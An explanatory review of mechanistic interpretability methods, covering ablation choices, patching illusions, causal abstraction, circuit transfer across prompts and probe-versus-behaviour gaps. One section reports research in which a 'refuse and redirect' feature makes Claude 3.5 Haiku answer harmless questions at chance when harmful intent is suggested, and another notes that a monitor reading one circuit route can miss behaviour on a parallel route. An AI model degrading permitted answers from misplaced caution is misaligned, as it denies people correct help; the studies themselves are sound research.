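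The edge belongs in the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task. Earlier researchers had run three discovery algorithms with resample ablation but judged the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to run the algorithms and to judge their results, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

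The other paper tested published circuits against an ideal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
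- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should have more effect than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
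| Choosing the right name, in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the full model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because it would never outperform the model. Shi and colleagues also found that both GPT-2 Small circuits were more faithful than random subgraphs up to 90% of the model's size. The failures of minimality show that the circuits included unnecessary edges. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit, and about half from the year circuit, without making them less faithful. Passing is not conclusive either, because a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a poor circuit would pass the equivalence and independence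 tests.

Later studies took up some of these points. Bayat Makou and colleagues used Miller and colleagues' software library, counted only the edges their search had selected, and repeated their main comparison with three kinds of ablation. The results still depended on the kind of ablation. In their three largest models, the edges common to all five conditions retained some accuracy under resample ablation but almost none under mean ablation.

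### Interventions that create the effect

Patching can mislead even when the score is sound. Patching a whole component uses an activation that the model produced. But when researchers are looking for a feature, they often patch only one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which can create an activation that the model would not produce on either prompt.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can produce a convincing but false result. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v, where v has length 1, researchers compute

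patched activation = a_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Here a_B is the activation on prompt B, and p_A and p_B measure how far each prompt's activation extends along v.

Suppose that a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can change the model's answer, but it is zero on both prompts. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so

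patched activation = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, and the answer changes. The model uses neither number to distinguish A from B. The patch used a difference that had no effect to activate a pathway that is dormant on both prompts. A researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the information the model uses to distinguish the two.

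An automated search for directions with a large effect on the output can easily find one like this. Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the position of a name, although Wang and colleagues' analysis suggested that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to the problem because many directions in their hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output.

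Another possibility is that the model does represent the feature in that layer, along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. They still use the method in the residual stream, which they consider less prone to the illusion. There they found a direction for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

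Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 to criticism of their search method. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that an explanation found this way is still useful because it lets researchers predict and manipulate the model. This is a good defence of using the explanation to control the model by patching it, since the patch does change the answer, but a poor defence of using it to forecast what the unpatched model will do, because the pathway is inactive on both original prompts.

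### Networks that match any algorithm

The matching test that Méloux and colleagues applied to their XOR network comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can map the network's internal states onto the algorithm's variables so that changing the states has the same effect as making the matching change to the variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to prevent "just-so stories" unrelated to a model's internal workings.

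The theory doesn't limit how complicated the mapping may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly mild assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations, and that some setting of the activations can produce each possible output. Roughly, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and select activations that give the required answer, so a perfect match doesn't show that the network itself carries out the algorithm.

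This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues achieved a 100% match between an algorithm for the name-completion task and language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also found matches in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but there is growing evidence that models encode some information non-linearly. A strict limit may therefore miss real mechanisms, while loosening it lets in spurious ones, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how strict to be. They found that as training progressed, a simpler mapping was enough for a perfect match. A match through a simple mapping is therefore some evidence that the network has learned the algorithm, but it doesn't show that no other algorithm fits, since the XOR network matched two.

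Random networks are also a useful check on other methods. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and that researchers should compare their findings with what the same method finds in randomised networks.

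In their own experiments, they trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model, and from 20 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The test is fairly demanding because the smallest possible p-value with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer's probe has to outperform the probes on all 20 copies to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

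Other findings survived the comparison with random networks. BERT's middle layers encoded parts of speech better than the random copies did, and so did the last layers of a small Pythia model for the locations of places. For circuits, the dead salmon paper relies on the exhaustive searches of small networks and on Sutter and colleagues' proof. The paper also calls the comparison with random networks a very low bar. A circuit that passes it reflects something the model learned, but may still be one of many that fit.

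### When does it matter which circuit is right?

If several circuits predict the same outputs, it may not matter which of them the model uses. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics in their study of small networks. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

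However, the two formulations agree about every possible experiment, whereas researchers usually know only that two circuits agree on the prompts they tested. The XOR network is an exception because, leaving aside the noise, it has only four possible inputs, and all 85 circuits give the right output on all four. Any of them can therefore predict the network's output, but nobody needs a circuit for that, because it is easy to run the network on all four inputs.

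With a language model, the forecasts that matter concern inputs nobody has tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. For example, XOR gives the same output as ordinary "or" unless both inputs are 1. If a study never includes that case, "the network computes XOR" and "the network computes or" both fit the data perfectly but predict opposite outputs for the missing case.

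Researchers can reduce this risk by testing circuits on a different kind of input, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their frequency bands. Their results are good evidence that the circuits are interchangeable, at least on average, for copying common and rare words. But in the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 78% to 93% of individual prompts. These mismatches matter little when forecasting average accuracy, but a lot when forecasting the result on a particular prompt.

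Which circuit is right also matters when someone wants to change or monitor the model. If either of two routes is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit for just one of them can be perfectly faithful, but disabling that route won't stop the behaviour. A monitor that reads only that route will miss cases where the model uses only the other. Further training might also change one route and leave the other intact.

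Bayat Makou and colleagues' results don't show whether the Pythia models have parallel routes like these or whether ACDC prunes a single mechanism in different ways. To find out, researchers would have to ablate several of the interchangeable circuits and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

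## Does a circuit found on some inputs explain the model on others?

Researchers usually name a circuit after a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. But they find it using one set of prompts, its discovery inputs, which often come from a handful of templates. Calling it the circuit for the task assumes that the model handles every version of the task the same way. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption by varying the prompts while keeping the task the same.

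### Testing circuits on variants of their own task

They used four tasks and three models: GPT-2 Small and two much larger chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks. Some were more complex, with three people in the sentence instead of two. Some changed the syntax, for example by swapping the order of the names, and others changed the vocabulary, for example by replacing "Mary" with "Person X".

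For each variant of a task that a model could do reasonably well, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They then ran that circuit on 200 test prompts from another variant and compared it with the circuit found on that other variant:

shortfall = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f is faithfulness, C_i is the circuit found on variant i, and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j. Transfer from i to j failed if the shortfall was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain, a margin of about 0.056 for a typical variant. The researchers compared only variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across the three models.

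| Task | Example | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | The sentence about Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | "The coin is in box K and the map is in box T. Box K contains the" | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | "10 + 50 =" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | A list of names that repeats and then breaks off | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

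A one-way result may mean that one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or that the two variants use different mechanisms that share some parts.

The worst failure was on entity binding in Qwen, with eight objects in eight boxes. The circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth object's own circuit scored 0.93. (Rai and colleagues' main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but their full results show 0.80.) The first object's circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on the second to seventh objects, so a researcher who stopped testing at the seventh would have had little warning of the sharp drop on the eighth. By contrast, the eighth object's circuit scored at least 0.86 at every position.

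The totals make failure look more uniform than it was. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and the criterion for failure is strict. In the addition task, no circuit fell more than about 0.03 short on another variant, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way. The circuit found on bare sums scored 1.00 when the sum was phrased as a question. Scores above 1 also distort the count. The eighth object's circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third object, while the third object's own circuit scored 1.08. The 0.96 counts as a failure because it is lower, although it is closer to the full model.

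At the usual 80% threshold, both transferred circuits would fall short in only four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Three of those four, one in each model, come from replacing names with letters, which is the study's most consistent sign that one task can involve more than one mechanism. Sequence completion succeeded in all nine pairs, which is good evidence that some mechanisms do carry over. That evidence covers a narrow range, though, because the researchers varied only how much of the earlier pattern the model had to match.

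Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can perform the same function, so comparing the circuits' edges would not have shown whether they transfer. Here the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58% of their combined edges.

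### Two mechanisms in one circuit

The standard workflow returns one circuit even when the inputs used to find it involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed tasks to see what happens when there are two. In Llama, the circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Since neither circuit could do the other's task, the researchers concluded that the model uses different mechanisms for the two.

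They then searched for one circuit on prompts drawn half from each task. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the dedicated circuit for each task. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit. About 28% of its edges appeared in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

This happens because the workflow averages each edge's importance over all the prompts. Suppose one edge has an importance of 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt, while another has 0 on every addition prompt and 0.6 on every entity-binding prompt. Over an equal mixture, their averages are 0.4 and 0.3. Both rank far above the edges that matter to neither task, so both enter the circuit. The faithfulness score is also an average over prompts. The two tasks' scores of 0.92 and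 0.70 average to 0.81, just above the usual threshold, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that the circuit contains two mechanisms.

The result depends partly on the search method. With plain edge attribution patching, which is less accurate than EAP-IG, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations of task pair and model. One exception was addition with entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had mostly captured addition. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that mixing can happen without showing in the score.

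They address this by sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which edges matter on each prompt, compress that record to 20 numbers, and group similar records with a standard clustering algorithm. They then search for a separate circuit in each group. When they mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction, the method also mostly put the two variants in separate groups.

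This does not prove that each group has its own mechanism, and Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test. The circuits from the groups divided the prompts cleanly between them in only four of those seven pairs, and randomly chosen groups also showed some division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. When they sorted variants of a single task, they also set the number of groups to the number of variants they had written, which someone with an unlabelled dataset could not do. Any errors in the importance scores also carry over into the groups.

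### The same heads with different inputs

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging in another way, by finding a circuit for each prompt in the name-completion task and then comparing the circuits. The method starts from the heads that affect the answer. To find out why a head attends to a particular token, it splits the head's input into signals from earlier components and removes the most important signals until the head's attention to that token drops below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure on the heads that produced those signals.

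In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they fell into more numerous, smaller families that depended on the template's wording instead.

The two GPT-2 families share many heads, including one of the name movers in layer 9, but that head receives very different signals in each. If the correct name comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, so the name mover attends to it. If the correct name comes first, this cue doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. This difference would not appear in a diagram that shows only the heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported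 subtle differences between the two name orders using another method.

Rai and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters, though mainly in one direction. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on prompts with the correct name first scored 0.52 on prompts with it second, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.85. In the reverse test, the circuit found on prompts with the correct name second scored 0.55 on prompts with it first, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. The descriptions of the signals are less certain. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a description that fitted them reliably better than it fitted random text. The method also doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to send a signal, and the researchers traced only prompts that the models answered correctly.

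In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found even more reuse on prompts changed so that the published algorithm should fail. Wang and colleagues had described GPT-2 Small as discarding the name that occurs twice. Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" into the sentence so that both names occur twice, and in a second version added another sentence about Mary. They measured how strongly the model and the original circuit preferred "Mary", and searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt.

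| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Newly found circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "John" repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | (same circuit) |
| "Mary" and "John" both twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The new circuits contained all 26 of the original heads and all 110 of the original edges. They added only 10 edges carrying information from the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. Rai and colleagues' results on a similar variant are consistent with this. In GPT-2 Small, the ordinary circuit scored 0.61 on sentences with an extra clause about the correct person, no worse than the 0.56 scored by the circuit found on those sentences.

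Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about its parts. But the original findings would have led to a wrong forecast of the model's behaviour. The algorithm implies that the model has no basis for choosing when both names are repeated, while the circuit chose correctly almost every time. The model's behaviour matched neither, because it still preferred "Mary" but the odds fell from about 33 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

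The original circuit did too well because of how researchers test it. They ablate every path outside the circuit, and the circuit's only path from a repeated name to the heads that detect duplicates starts at the second "John". With the path from the second "Mary" ablated, those heads could detect only "John" as a duplicate, which revealed the answer. The full model receives both signals, which conflict. The original prompts have no second "Mary", so the flaw had no effect there.

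### Good averages and bad cases

A circuit's output can also differ from the model's on ordinary prompts from the circuit's own task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. They ran each circuit 1,000 times on each of 1,000 prompts from its task, drawing the replacement activations from a different prompt each time. They compared the circuit's output with the model's using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 if they are identical.

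For the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. One of the worst prompts mentioned Erica and Justin and described Justin giving a kiss. The model's top answer was "Erica" and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four involved a basketball. Half of the ten took their replacement activations from the same unrelated prompt, so the replacements probably contributed too.

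Wang and colleagues had used gentler replacements. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts as the original datasets had, keeping the place and the object the same, the average divergence fell, but the name circuit's worst-case divergence was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The circuit for choosing a later year did much better, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases under the harsher test.

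A more systematic mismatch between circuit and model appears on the prompts that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested four circuits for the name task in GPT-2 Small, including the original. Under mean ablation, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those that it got wrong. The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors, whereas choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half.

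Errors on this task are rare (225 in one set of 26,000 prompts), so they barely affect an average. But a circuit can also reproduce errors poorly when they are common. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the inputs used to find a circuit wrong, yet that circuit reproduced only 54.4% of the model's wrong choices, compared with 80.3% of its correct ones. Some of the gap arises because models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, which is also when a small discrepancy in the circuit can change the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers for which the top two options were equally close, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the circuits for the name task still did worse on errors.

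The missing information was in attention heads outside the original circuit. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore at particular token positions, then tested the enlarged circuit on new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 Small succeeds at the task but predicts its failures poorly.

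### From familiar inputs to new ones

The inputs used to find a circuit can fail to reveal what the model relies on in unfamiliar situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed this with small transformers trained to close nested brackets. They simplified the numbers that determine where one attention head attends, as researchers often do to make a head easier to interpret. On bracket patterns from training, a simplified version with only four dimensions gave the same answer as the original almost every time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

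A simplified model can also perform better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues forced the head to attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original.

They found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce the match. The gap was largest for tasks that require using context precisely, such as copying a name from earlier in the code. These were small models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time rather than extracting a circuit. But a circuit is also a simplified model, and researchers choose what it keeps by looking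 at familiar inputs.

One response is to make the search less sensitive to the exact choice of prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search on many random subsets of the discovery inputs and keep only the components that nearly always make the same side of the cut. They prove that these decisions would survive up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

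r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here p is the chance of deleting each example from a subset, τ is the share of subsets that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, the formula gives log 0.6 / log 0.9 ≈ 4.8, so the guarantee covers four changed examples. Changing four examples is very different from using a new kind of prompt. In the researchers' tests, the resulting circuits had up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary circuits on unfamiliar images, but the proof does not cover that improvement.

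### Stating the range of a circuit

A claim about a circuit should therefore specify the kinds of input on which researchers tested it, and give the results for each kind separately. It should also state how often the circuit agrees with the model on individual prompts, including those that the model gets wrong. For the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, a defensible version would be something like this:

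- On sentences from 15 templates, with two names of which one is repeated, these 26 heads reproduce about 87% of the model's average logit difference. This holds under mean ablation with the MLP layers intact.
- The circuit nearly always makes the same choice as the model when the model is right, and seldom does when it is wrong.
- The signals that reach the name movers depend on the order of the names.
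- If both names are repeated, the model uses the same heads with additional inputs, and the original circuit overstates its performance.

To use a circuit for forecasting, people must also be able to recognise in advance which inputs it covers. Anyone can check whether a new sentence has two names and repeats only one of them, without running the model. Prompts that an algorithm grouped because they activate similar edges may have no such description. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to their groups. If the only way is to run the model on the prompt and trace its edges, the model's answer will be available before the forecast.

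## Can a mechanism be present while the behaviour is absent?

A trained network can contain a mechanism without showing the behaviour expected from it. This happens in three ways. The model may have the information it needs for a task but give an answer that doesn't reflect it. A mechanism may be active on an input while a competing mechanism determines the output. Or a mechanism may stay inactive until a particular trigger appears. In each case, someone who has correctly identified what is inside the model can still predict the wrong behaviour.

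### Information that a probe can read and the output does not reflect

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested language models on medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. They gave the models 400 short cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. They counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). The researchers then trained a linear probe on each of the model's 28 layers, and the best probe, at layer 23, separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

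Basu and colleagues call the difference a knowledge-action gap and put it at 53 percentage points. They subtract a detection rate at a single threshold, 45.1%, from an AUROC, which measures ranking, so the two figures are on different scales. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified about 96% of the 400 cases correctly and the model about 70%, while calling every case benign would have scored 64%.

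Some of the remaining difference comes from the list of phrases, which missed advice in the third person, such as telling a care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list, Qwen's detection rate rose to 72.9%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. The model had therefore acted in about half of the cases first counted as failures.

The probe's score has a problem too. Half of the 400 cases were vignettes written by a doctor, and the other half were real messages from patient encounters:

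| Source | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a doctor | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

Doctors wrote most of the hazardous cases, while most of the benign cases are real, so a probe could do well just by telling the two styles of writing apart. A classifier that called every doctor-written case hazardous would catch 132/144 = 91.7% of the hazards and clear 188/256 = 73.4% of the benign cases, for an AUROC of (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

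Basu and colleagues report no probe that they trained and tested on cases from one source, and no other control for this. Their figures do limit how much the source can explain, though. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazardous case with a benign one, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranks about 664 of those pairs wrongly. In 132 × 68 = 8,976 of the pairs, a doctor wrote both cases, so the source gives nothing away. Even if all 664 errors fell among those, the probe would still rank about 93% of them correctly. (This treats the AUROC as one count over all 400 cases. If the researchers averaged it over the five rounds of cross-validation, the bound is only approximate.)

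The probe must therefore detect more than the source, but what it detects may be shallow. A probe already reached an AUROC of 0.964 at the earliest layer, where the averaged activations reflect little more than which words the prompt contains, so much of the separation seems to come from vocabulary. "Knowledge" suggests an assessment of the danger, which is much more than a difference in vocabulary that a trained classifier can exploit. The probe also learned from the doctors' labels, whereas the model had only a short instruction.

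Basu and colleagues next tried to correct the model's errors by altering its activations, using four methods. One used Steerling-8B, a language model built to route information through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which researchers can turn up or down. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into features, only a few of which should be active at once. The table gives the strongest reported result for each method, except that it omits a variant of concept steering that performed about the same.

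| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 20 hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Fixing 20 hazard features from a sparse autoencoder in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None at this strength |

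The title's "without actionability" fairly summarises these attempts, since none corrected even a quarter of the misses without doing more harm than good. It's less clear that they show the model doesn't use what the probe reads. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the altered features in the second row. But the alteration changed no verdict even at double strength, and random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak. The autoencoder was also rough. The researchers trained it on only the 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active at each token, so it was hardly sparse.

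The last two rows are nearly the same experiment. In both, the researchers steered Qwen along the difference between its average activations on the hazards it had detected and on those it had missed. At strength 1, neither version produced a net gain. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction gained a net 10 cases while a random direction lost 6, so the layer 23 direction had some real influence.

This direction also differs from the one that separates hazardous from benign cases. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.50, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Because the model had answered so many of the "missed" hazards sensibly, the first direction may partly capture how the model phrases its advice. Nobody steered Qwen along the hazard direction, which would have been the most direct test of whether the model uses that information.

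### Beliefs and moves in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap in a setting where the right move is always clear. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, navigate a text maze on a 9 × 9 grid. The model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid and chose one of four directions.

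Over 3,194 steps, probes estimated from the model's activations where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers call the result a belief, meaning only what a probe can decode. They also fitted a value to each state of the maze so that the values explained the model's own moves as well as possible. The belief-action gap is then

R = max over a′ of E[g(s_a′)] − E[g(s_a)]

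Here a is the move the model made, a′ is any of the four moves, s_a is the state that follows from a, and g is the fitted value of a state. E is an average over the states the model might be in, weighted by the probes' probabilities.

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving up is worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, an average of 0.8. Moving left is worth 0.5 from the first cell and 1 from the second, an average of 0.6. If the model moves left, the gap between the best move and the one it made is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A gap of zero means the model made the best move given its decoded belief and fitted values, even if both were wrong.

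The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move before it had done any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. The model's moves therefore became more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less accurate. In maze states absent from their training data, the probes placed the model within one step of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Their accuracy on whether it held the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

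The measured size of the gap may be misleading. On new cases, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would predict 25%. A large gap before reasoning may therefore mean that the fitted values described the model's preferences badly, rather than that the model disregarded what it represented. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the two sets of values separately, so 0.467 and 0.268 are not strictly in the same units.

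Their other evidence doesn't depend on those values. In separate runs, they asked the model direct questions about the same grids. In three cases, which they offer only as illustrations, it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but chose to move that way. They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move, to track how its preferred move changed. In the subset of decisions where they also collected the model's reports about its current situation, the preference changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of those changes, all six reports stayed correct.

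Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the model's move by altering its activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. They could predict fairly well from these activations how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the activations entirely with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

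Changing the text worked far better. The researchers appended a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues conclude only that their edits failed to control the move, not that the model leaves the decodable information unused. The edits may have failed partly because of their location. The researchers chose it because it reveals how decided the model is, but the model may represent the move itself elsewhere. Some readable features may also have little influence on later components. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change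 the model's behaviour. A probe doesn't measure those connections.

### A right answer that loses to a refusal

In the maze and clinic examples, nobody identified what stopped the information from reaching the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) came closer in a preliminary study of what it calls harm pressure. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

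One of the three explanations considered was that the harmful context might change which option the model represents as correct. The test used a feature that normally responds to correct answers. The feature responded less strongly than before, but in 93% of cases it still responded more to the right option than to the wrong one.

Another possibility was that the model still selected the right answer and a later component reversed the choice. Certain attention heads make this selection. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well a query from the current token matches that token's key, and features on either side can raise or lower the match. On an ordinary question, a query-side feature signals that an answer is needed and matches the correct-answer feature on the key side, so the heads attend to the right option and carry its letter forward. If a later component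 were reversing the choice, the heads would still attend to the right option under harm pressure, but they often attended to the wrong one.

The remaining explanation was interference with the heads themselves. The harmful statement activates a query-side feature that Anthropic calls "refuse and redirect" because, in other text, it appears where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Its interaction with key-side features that detect harm lowers attention to the tokens where those features are active. At a typical answer-selecting head, this effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature has almost no direct effect on the correct-answer feature.

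The normal match and this interference operate together, and the right and wrong options receive similar amounts of attention. When the researchers suppressed the refuse-and-redirect feature, accuracy recovered to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result. The narrower intervention is better evidence for the proposed mechanism because it leaves the feature's other effects unchanged.

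The mechanism for choosing the right answer remained active under harm pressure and still contributed to the output, but no longer determined it. A researcher who had studied these heads only on ordinary questions could have described them accurately and still had no reason to expect any errors.

Suppressing the harm-detecting features on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, as would be expected if those features reduce attention to it. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm across many layers, so that suppressing one feature is not enough, and adds that its features may not capture everything involved. The researchers also don't know where the interference came from. The base model, before the training that turned it into an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly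 even with the harmful statements. The later training may have created the mechanism or extended one that already existed.

The same model can also make the opposite error and answer when it should have declined. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question or replies that it doesn't know. A "can't answer" circuit is active by default, and features that respond to familiar people and things suppress it, which allows the model to answer.

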